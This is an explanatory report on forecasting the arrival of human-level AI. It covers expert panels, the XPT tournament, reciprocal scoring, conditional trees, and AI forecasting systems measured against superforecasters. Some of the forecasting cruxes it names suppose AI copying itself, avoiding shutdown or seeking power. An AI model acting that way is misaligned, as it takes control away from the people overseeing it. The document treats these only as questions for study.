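new estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of the others' estimates

Here w is the weight that people give to their own answer. If everyone is equally connected and has the same w, the group's average doesn't change. The average moves towards the truth if the most accurate people change their answers least, as they did in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

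The table shows this for four people who estimate 100, 140, 150 and 170 when the true value is 100. Each person's w is 0.5 unless the table gives another value. For simplicity, "the group's average" includes the person's own answer.

| What people see | Revised estimates | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 140, 150, 170 | 140 |
| The group's average | 120, 140, 145, 155 | 140 |
| The group's average, and the most accurate person has a w of 0.9 | 104, 140, 145, 155 | 136 |
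| Only the person who said 170, who sees the other three | 135, 155, 160, 150 | 150 |
| Only the person who said 100, who sees the other three | 127, 120, 125, 135 | 127 |

In the second row, the spread of the answers halves but the average is as wrong as before, so the closer agreement is not a sign of greater accuracy.

Network structure explains why centralised and decentralised groups had different results in the 2017 experiment. It explains less of the contrast with the 2011 experiment, in which everyone saw the same information and nobody had a special position. Differences in the number and size of the groups, the questions and how researchers measured error may all have contributed. Under the model, an equally connected group can also fail to improve if the people who stick to their answers are no more accurate than the rest.

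That last possibility matters for AI because confident forecasters may not be more accurate. *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic. If such people change their minds least, discussion will pull the panel towards their optimism. A panel could also become centralised without the organisers intending it, if most members rely on the same widely read scenario or the same company leaders' remarks.

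Discussion can make experts less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* compared experts' estimates of risks to New Zealand's bays before and after a workshop. Afterwards, the experts were more consistent and gave wider intervals. The paper presents this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence, but wider intervals reduce overconfidence only if the first ones were too narrow.

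The strongest evidence that teamwork improves forecasts still comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose teams used a website where members could see and comment on one another's forecasts. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the elite teams were more accurate than their members' individual accuracy would have predicted, and their members wrote more and longer explanations. The teams also had two advantages that people debating HLMI lack. News about their questions kept coming in, so members could tell one another what they had missed. And once questions closed, members could see whose comments had been useful.

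### Four months of debate in the XPT

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, was a much harder test of discussion. The plan, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes it, was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that they would converge on good predictions. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament had four stages:

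1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members debated and revised their forecasts.
4. Teams read explanations that other teams had written, and members made their final forecasts.

According to the tournament's working paper, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly swaps the two numbers on its results page.

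The experts and superforecasters did not converge. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the gap was widest on AI and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format in comments below that announcement. One said that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third comment, which another participant largely endorsed, gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed may therefore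 have been atypical, and perhaps unusually hard to persuade.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

A smaller project in April and May 2023 avoided many of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" group had 11 domain experts, recruited through staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

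Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median forecasts changed as follows:

| Group | Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Much of this small change was a response to news rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

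Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median year was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants. The sceptics expected a very long delay between AI becoming this capable and taking over from people. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

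Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change people's views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer should on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

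The effect is small partly because of how probabilities work. Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. Both think a particular warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the sign appears | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
| If it doesn't | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |
| Average, weighted 20% and 80% | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

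The average gap is still 24 points, however much the sign would change either person's mind. This is always true when two people agree on how likely the sign is and the same person would have the higher forecast whether or not it appears. They can expect to end up closer only if they disagree about how likely the sign is, because then one of them will be more surprised than the other. These groups often found that they agreed about the next few years, which gives them little reason to expect events by 2030 to settle the dispute.

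### Why so few people changed their minds

Poor communication may have limited convergence in the XPT, but it cannot be the main reason that forecasts barely moved in the smaller project. Participants there talked directly and at length, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the smaller project chose people who strongly disagreed, so people with moderate views might have converged.

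Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when errors would soon be exposed and embarrassing. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation, but people who sincerely believed the danger would come later would make the same forecasts. A better test would be to give an equally divided group a question that would be answered within a few months, and see whether they were more willing to change their forecasts.

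The lack of movement may also have been reasonable. People who had studied AI risk for years had probably met most of the arguments before, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence. Neither side could point to a track record that gave the other reason to defer. Scores for the XPT's near-term questions were not published until 2025, and they were almost equal for the two groups overall.

The best-supported explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions about what counts as evidence. The sceptics in the smaller project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants reasoned from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Debate about facts could leave both assumptions unchanged. This would also explain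 why the questions the concerned group found most informative were mostly about research into making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

Group loyalty could also have played a part. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants mostly took such a change to mean that important new information had appeared, though some may have wanted to agree with people they respected.

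The sceptics were seldom persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they said they expected to raise their forecasts if tests showed that real AI systems had dangerous abilities.

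## How can forecasts be scored when the answer is decades away?

A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the outcome becomes known while the reward still matters to the forecaster. To score forecasts sooner, researchers have paid forecasters to predict each other's answers, planned to let a panel vote on what has happened, and looked for earlier events that should change people's long-range views. None of these methods has yet shown whose AI timeline is right.

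### Why a distant prize does little

Under the Brier score, someone who believes a probability is q but reports p worsens their expected score by (p − q)². Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 for a perfect score and proportionally less for worse ones. A forecaster who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2060, but reports 40%, expects to lose 0.2² × $1,000, or $40. If the organiser pays in 2060 and she discounts future money by 5% a year, that is equivalent to losing about $8 in 2026. She could easily gain more than that from the attention a bold forecast attracts.

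The organiser also has to wait decades to learn which forecasters to trust. Tetlock and colleagues collected their long-range political forecasts in 1988 and 1997, but did not analyse them until 2022 and 2023. Organisers can seldom avoid this wait by scoring old predictions instead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge.

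### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a prize that doesn't depend on the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

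The aim is to make careful research the best way to win. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three answers match.

1. If all three answer 0, they win, and nobody gains by changing their answer. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so the prize alone does not rule out laziness.
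2. Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that at least one person will. Bob and Charlie can win only by matching her answer.
3. They expect anyone who does the modelling to reach the same answer, so their best strategy is to do it too.

Accuracy then becomes what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. But the argument assumes that careful forecasters will agree. Their dates for HLMI are decades apart, so even a careful forecaster still has to guess which view the other group will favour.

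Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which a forecaster wants to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is the average of other people's forecasts. She cares about the truth with strength α, the organiser's prize has size π, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects others to report:

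f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π)

In the model, each person has one independent, unbiased clue and no other information. Her clue is then her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, so she reports it honestly. A larger prize also gives her a reason to work harder to get a better clue.

Shared information changes this result. Suppose everyone has read a report that points to HLMI in 2040, and one forecaster also has equally reliable private evidence for 2060. Her honest estimate is 2050. She assumes that each person in the other group also has private evidence, which she expects to point to 2050 on average. Their honest estimates should therefore average 2045, so she should report 2045 to win. If she thinks they will reason the same way, she should report 2042 or 2043, and further rounds of this reasoning bring everyone to 2040. Private evidence then has no effect on the forecasts,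 unless people care enough about the truth to give up some of the prize.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works better for an obscure article in a foreign language than for unpublished results inside an AI company, which all 50 would miss for the same reason.

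### The experiment on payment rules

In June 2021, the same researchers tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people as accurate as ordinary scoring does. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups with different rules for winning one of five $100 prizes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters competed on accuracy.

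| What decided the prizes | People | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the random-draw group, and more negative numbers are better. For median forecasts, reciprocal and ordinary scoring gave almost the same accuracy (p = 0.40), and both did better than the random draw. Ordinary scoring did better on the measure that used all five percentiles (p = 0.03), although that measure penalises wide ranges even when the uncertainty justifies them. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

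This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to match a skilled panel, but the experiment had two advantages that a survey on HLMI would lack. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect them to aim for the truth. If two groups forecast HLMI under reciprocal scoring, neither can expect the other's prize to depend on what happens. The outcomes in the experiment were also less than four weeks away, and recent data are a much better guide to next month's oil price than to AI in 2050.

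### When both groups are wrong

The obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared mistakes. If both groups expect HLMI in 2040 and it arrives in 2070, everyone who answered 2040 still gets the top score.

In Karger and colleagues' second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

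But the forecasts of total deaths were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had used the same published models and news, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary scoring might have produced the same forecasts, but it would not have rewarded them.

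The policy rankings were harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Some fit later research, such as the low ranking for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Others fit less well. The forecasters considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single measure, but several later studies found relatively weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

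Reciprocal scoring can also hide disagreement. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. The difference could be much larger for AI. A sceptic who gives HLMI a 5% chance by 2040, but expects the other group's median to be 40%, would expect to score best by reporting 40%. Organisers could ask for her own belief separately, but they could not reward its accuracy until 2040.

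### Letting a panel decide what happened

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a group of people later says. For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this compares a forecast with a judgement that people make after seeing how AI has developed, so the forecasters still have to wait for that judgement.

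A vote provides a clear answer even when the definition leaves room for argument, but each forecast then combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose an expert thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2100. She sees an 85% chance that most panelists would recognise it if it arrived, and a 5% chance that most would wrongly announce it if it hadn't. She should answer 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 77%. If she expects the panel to take several years to agree, she should also forecast a later date for the vote than for AGI itself. The institute has planned surveys only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 would require reconvening the panel or recruiting a new one.

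The panel's question about AI progress by 2030 also depends on a future vote, in which panelists will choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid. The institute reported these shares as probabilities until readers objected in November 2025.

Three hypothetical experts show how far the expected share can differ from the probability:

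| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share who choose "rapid" if it happens | Share who choose it otherwise | Average share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 25% | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Hugo | 10% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Ivo | 50% | 45% | 5% | 25% |

All three should answer 25%, because the institute scores the question by squared error, which makes the average share the best answer. Ivo and Hugo should give the same answer even though Ivo's probability of rapid progress is five times Hugo's, because Hugo expects many panelists to see rapid progress where there is none, while Ivo expects many to overlook it when it happens.

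The institute's corrected wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. The question was more than three pages long, and at least one respondent later said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave the share and others a probability.

Readers also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected less had no lower option, so a vote for "slow" in 2030 could mean steady improvement or almost none.

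One of the report's authors defended the use of a future vote because researchers can score and reward the answers, which they can't do with an expert's opinion of how fast AI will advance. Critics suggested asking for both the probability of each scenario and the expected vote. This would have made the survey longer, but it would have distinguished Gita, Hugo and Ivo.

### Finding early questions that matter

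Researchers can also look for questions that will be settled soon and whose answers would change long-range forecasts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change the estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events that shows the new probability of extinction if each one happens. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions.

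They ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to change their forecast after learning the answer. For a long-range event U and an early event c, it is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are: D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Dividing the result by its highest possible value gives the percentage of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

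Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045. She also gives a 30% chance that AI will run a research project without human help by 2030, and she would raise her HLMI forecast to 80% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast has to fall to about 37%, because the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 50%. Learning the answer in 2030 would remove about 12% of her uncertainty on average. If she had given the early event only a 1% chance, the answer would remove about 0.3%, since she would almost certainly learn only that the event hadn't happened, as she expected.

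Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The websites had not chosen their questions to predict extinction, so the comparison mainly shows that organisers can find more informative questions if they look for them.

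Even good questions removed only a small part of the uncertainty. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely, and it removed 3.6% of the uncertainty. A question for 2050 about AI causing many deaths removed 6.3%. The best of the popular questions removed 0.28%.

All eight raters had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1%. A single rater could greatly change the average, and for every question at least one rater expected to learn little or nothing. The researchers' first filter, which used judgements made in about a minute, had rejected the question that later scored highest, so it may have rejected other good ones. The raters also had to predict how they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues can check those predictions only as the questions close, beginning in 2030.

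### A pilot on faster AI research

A pilot survey that METR published with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 is closer to AI timelines. In it, eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute increases fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

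Participants also said what they would expect if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The first two rows of the table show their median answers. The last row is a calculation that assumes both groups give this milestone a 30% chance.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI reaches the milestone | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |
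| If it does not | 19.8% | 3.7% | 16 points |

METR concludes that finding out whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The calculation suggests that this is true only if AI succeeds. If it fails, the superforecasters should lower their forecasts while the experts hardly move, and the gap grows. (This is approximate, because group medians do not have to average out as one person's probabilities do.)

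The experts' median barely changed, which is odd because better AI researchers should make faster progress more likely. With eight people, the median depends on the middle two answers, and METR warns that some of its figures are fragile. Neither group thought above-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be very informative, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

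The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would bring enormous change. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

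The panel was not representative. METR chose experts for their machine learning research or their experience forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently.

### Could an early result show who is right?

Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI by 2035 and gives AI a 60% chance of mastering month-long research projects by 2028, while another expects HLMI after 2070 and gives AI a 15% chance. If AI succeeds, the result favours the first forecaster by 4 to 1. If AI fails, the result favours the second by about 2 to 1, because the second gave failure an 85% chance and the first gave it 40%.

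That is useful evidence about their views of AI research, but it supports their dates for HLMI only if those dates depend on the same reasoning. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was not clearly related to their beliefs about risks by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring but acknowledges that its benefits may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

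Researchers could test whether reciprocal scoring still helps with longer-term forecasts by repeating the 2021 experiment with questions that close after one, five and ten years. They would randomly assign forecasters to two groups, paying one for matching a skilled panel's forecasts and promising the other a prize based on the outcome. If the first group were as accurate at ten years as at one, the case for using reciprocal scoring for HLMI would be stronger, though the full test would take ten years.

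## Can AI forecasters serve on the panel?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions that close within a few months. They could reasonably join a panel that predicts next year's benchmark scores. There is much less evidence that they can forecast the arrival of HLMI. Adding several systems to a panel may also help little more than adding one, because they tend to make the same errors.

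### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a program that lets it search the news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in five steps:

1. The program gives the question to several "agents", each a separate run of a language model.
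2. Each agent searches news sources and uses what it finds to choose its next search.
3. Each agent writes out its reasoning and gives a probability, without seeing the other agents' answers.
4. A supervising agent looks for disagreements in the reasoning, runs further searches to settle them and produces a combined forecast.
5. The program applies a statistical correction to that forecast.

The system needs several runs because any one of them may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. A simple average of the runs was hard to beat. A supervisor model that read all the forecasts and picked a final probability did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. It did better when its task was to check disputed facts.

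The correction in the last step is necessary because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which changes a probability p into p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The analyst chooses a and b using questions with known answers. If b is 0, this is the same as extremising with a power of a. The researchers give the example of an event that deserves 85% but that the model puts at 60%. A power of 2 would raise the 60% only to 69%, and reaching 85% would take a power of about 4.3.

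### Testing on questions that have already closed

An AI forecaster can build a track record much faster than a person. Alur and colleagues tested theirs on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, whereas few AI researchers have even 20 scored forecasts. Developers can also run a system on old questions, change its instructions and rerun it with no memory of the first attempt, as the Hindustan Times explains. They still need to set some questions aside for a final test, since repeated changes may improve its forecasts only on the questions used to develop it.

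Old questions can leak their answers to an AI forecaster in two ways. A model trained in 2025 has probably processed articles about who won the 2024 US presidential election, so asking it to "forecast" that election tests its memory. A search can also return a page that someone wrote or updated after the event. Alur and colleagues built a separate process to detect such leaks, and tested their system on only a small sample of prediction markets that were still open.

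The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. The results take longer to arrive, and by then the developers may have replaced the model, so a good record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. About half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast.

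The gap between the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could well be somewhat worse than superforecasters (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

AI seems to have reached parity sooner than forecasters expected. In a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat this benchmark by 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The July result does not prove these dates wrong, because matching the benchmark is easier than beating it.

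Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it makes four main objections:

- The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are part of their usual method.
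- Some "market" questions were really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.
- Systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Some superforecasters also argued in their LEAP answers, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that so many systems are being tested that one will eventually pass by luck. If 20 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5% chance of ranking above the superforecasters, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

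Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The startups, in turn, have a commercial reason to promote AI forecasters. Good Judgment's point about the old baseline is still strong, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

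The objection that AI forecasters copy the market is only partly right. Alur and colleagues found that their system was less accurate than market prices, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. If the system had only copied the prices, adding its forecasts to them could not have improved accuracy.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts about US interest rates, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s in percentage terms. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, since their Brier score of 0 was only slightly better than the 0.0064 that a 92% forecast would have received.

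### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On September 5, an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

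The Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects who wins. The entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters with excellent track records answer the same new questions as AI bots. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the correct answer on a question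 where the professionals gave it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points had a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that the professionals were better. It also does not prove that the teams were equal, because these figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A real lead of 5 points for either side would fit the data.

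This comparison avoids several of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench. The professionals answered current questions, and in the spring season they had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. Only the earlier seasons showed the large human lead that Good Judgment had cited from Metaculus's results.

Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten when Metaculus ranked people and bots together in the summer. The bots' combined forecast may have caught up with the professionals' because pooling helped the bots more. If the professionals could again see each other's forecasts, each of them had already learned from the group before Metaculus combined their answers.

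### Ten selected bots or all 274

In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The larger team's score is equivalent to giving the right answer a 62% probability on a question where the professionals gave it 70%.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains that for the spring season Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals did not answer, then tested the top ten on questions both groups answered. Metaculus had used this method since early 2025, so it probably chose the ten summer bots the same way. Their advantage should therefore reflect skill that carried over to new questions. If Metaculus had picked them after seeing how they did against the professionals, some would have been chosen through luck, and the result would mean little.

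The team of 274 bots differed from the smaller team in quality as well as size, so the comparison does not show that small panels are better than large ones. To test size alone, Metaculus could draw ten bots at random, repeat this many times and compare those teams with the full 274. The random teams would probably do no better than the full team.

The spring results give some idea of how team size and bot quality interact. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten did better, scoring around −2. Scores then got worse as Metaculus added lower-ranked bots, until they levelled off at about 50 bots. More than a third of the season's 173 bots were Metaculus's own, all using the same basic instructions, mostly with different models. Adding many of them brought in weaker forecasts without much new information.

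This supports selecting human panel members by their accuracy on one set of questions and checking it on another. Researchers should test performance weights the same way. But the bots' questions closed within months, so the ten best bots might not be the best at forecasting 2050.

### Different models with the same errors

AI systems from different companies can make similar forecasting errors, so a panel of three may be less diverse than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was almost the same on the 414 questions left after the study removed possible leaks. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

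If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models reduces the typical error by about 8%, and adding more such models can't bring the reduction above about 12%. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 32%.

These figures may overstate the difference between models and people. If an event that everyone reasonably considered 30% likely happens, everyone is wrong in the same direction, even if they used different evidence. Unpredictable outcomes therefore raise the correlation between errors in any group. The human range comes from other research with different questions, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

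Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine models. They work at Mantic, a British forecasting startup. They relied on an identity for the squared error of an average forecast:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If two models give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Each forecast is 15 percentage points from their average of 75%, so the second term is 0.15² = 0.0225. Subtracting this from 0.085 gives 0.0625, the squared error of a 75% forecast. If the two models always gave the same forecast, averaging them would not reduce the error.

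The researchers tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Without xAI's Grok 4, the best possible team scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, although Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could largely replace it. The researchers picked the best team and measured its score on the same 113 questions, so that score is probably too high, and the exact differences are uncertain.

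Discussion between models also seems to require variety to be useful. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same model. In another study, giving each agent different evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions.

### People and AI systems together

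An AI system can also help the human members of a panel. The same review describes a preregistered experiment in which people made more accurate forecasts with an AI assistant, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why the assistant helped. People may have learned something from its answers, or thought about the questions for longer.

Many skilled forecasters already work this way. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's system like another professional. If panelists use the same few models for research, their errors could become more alike, even if each person becomes more accurate. Organisers could measure both effects by asking panelists to forecast before and after consulting an AI system.

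### Conditional questions and distant dates

Forecasters answering the LEAP question about AGI give a date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. AI forecasters may do badly on conditional questions like this. Astral Codex Ten reports, from a conversation with Forecasting Research Institute staff, that the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The staff, who were preparing a new test, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

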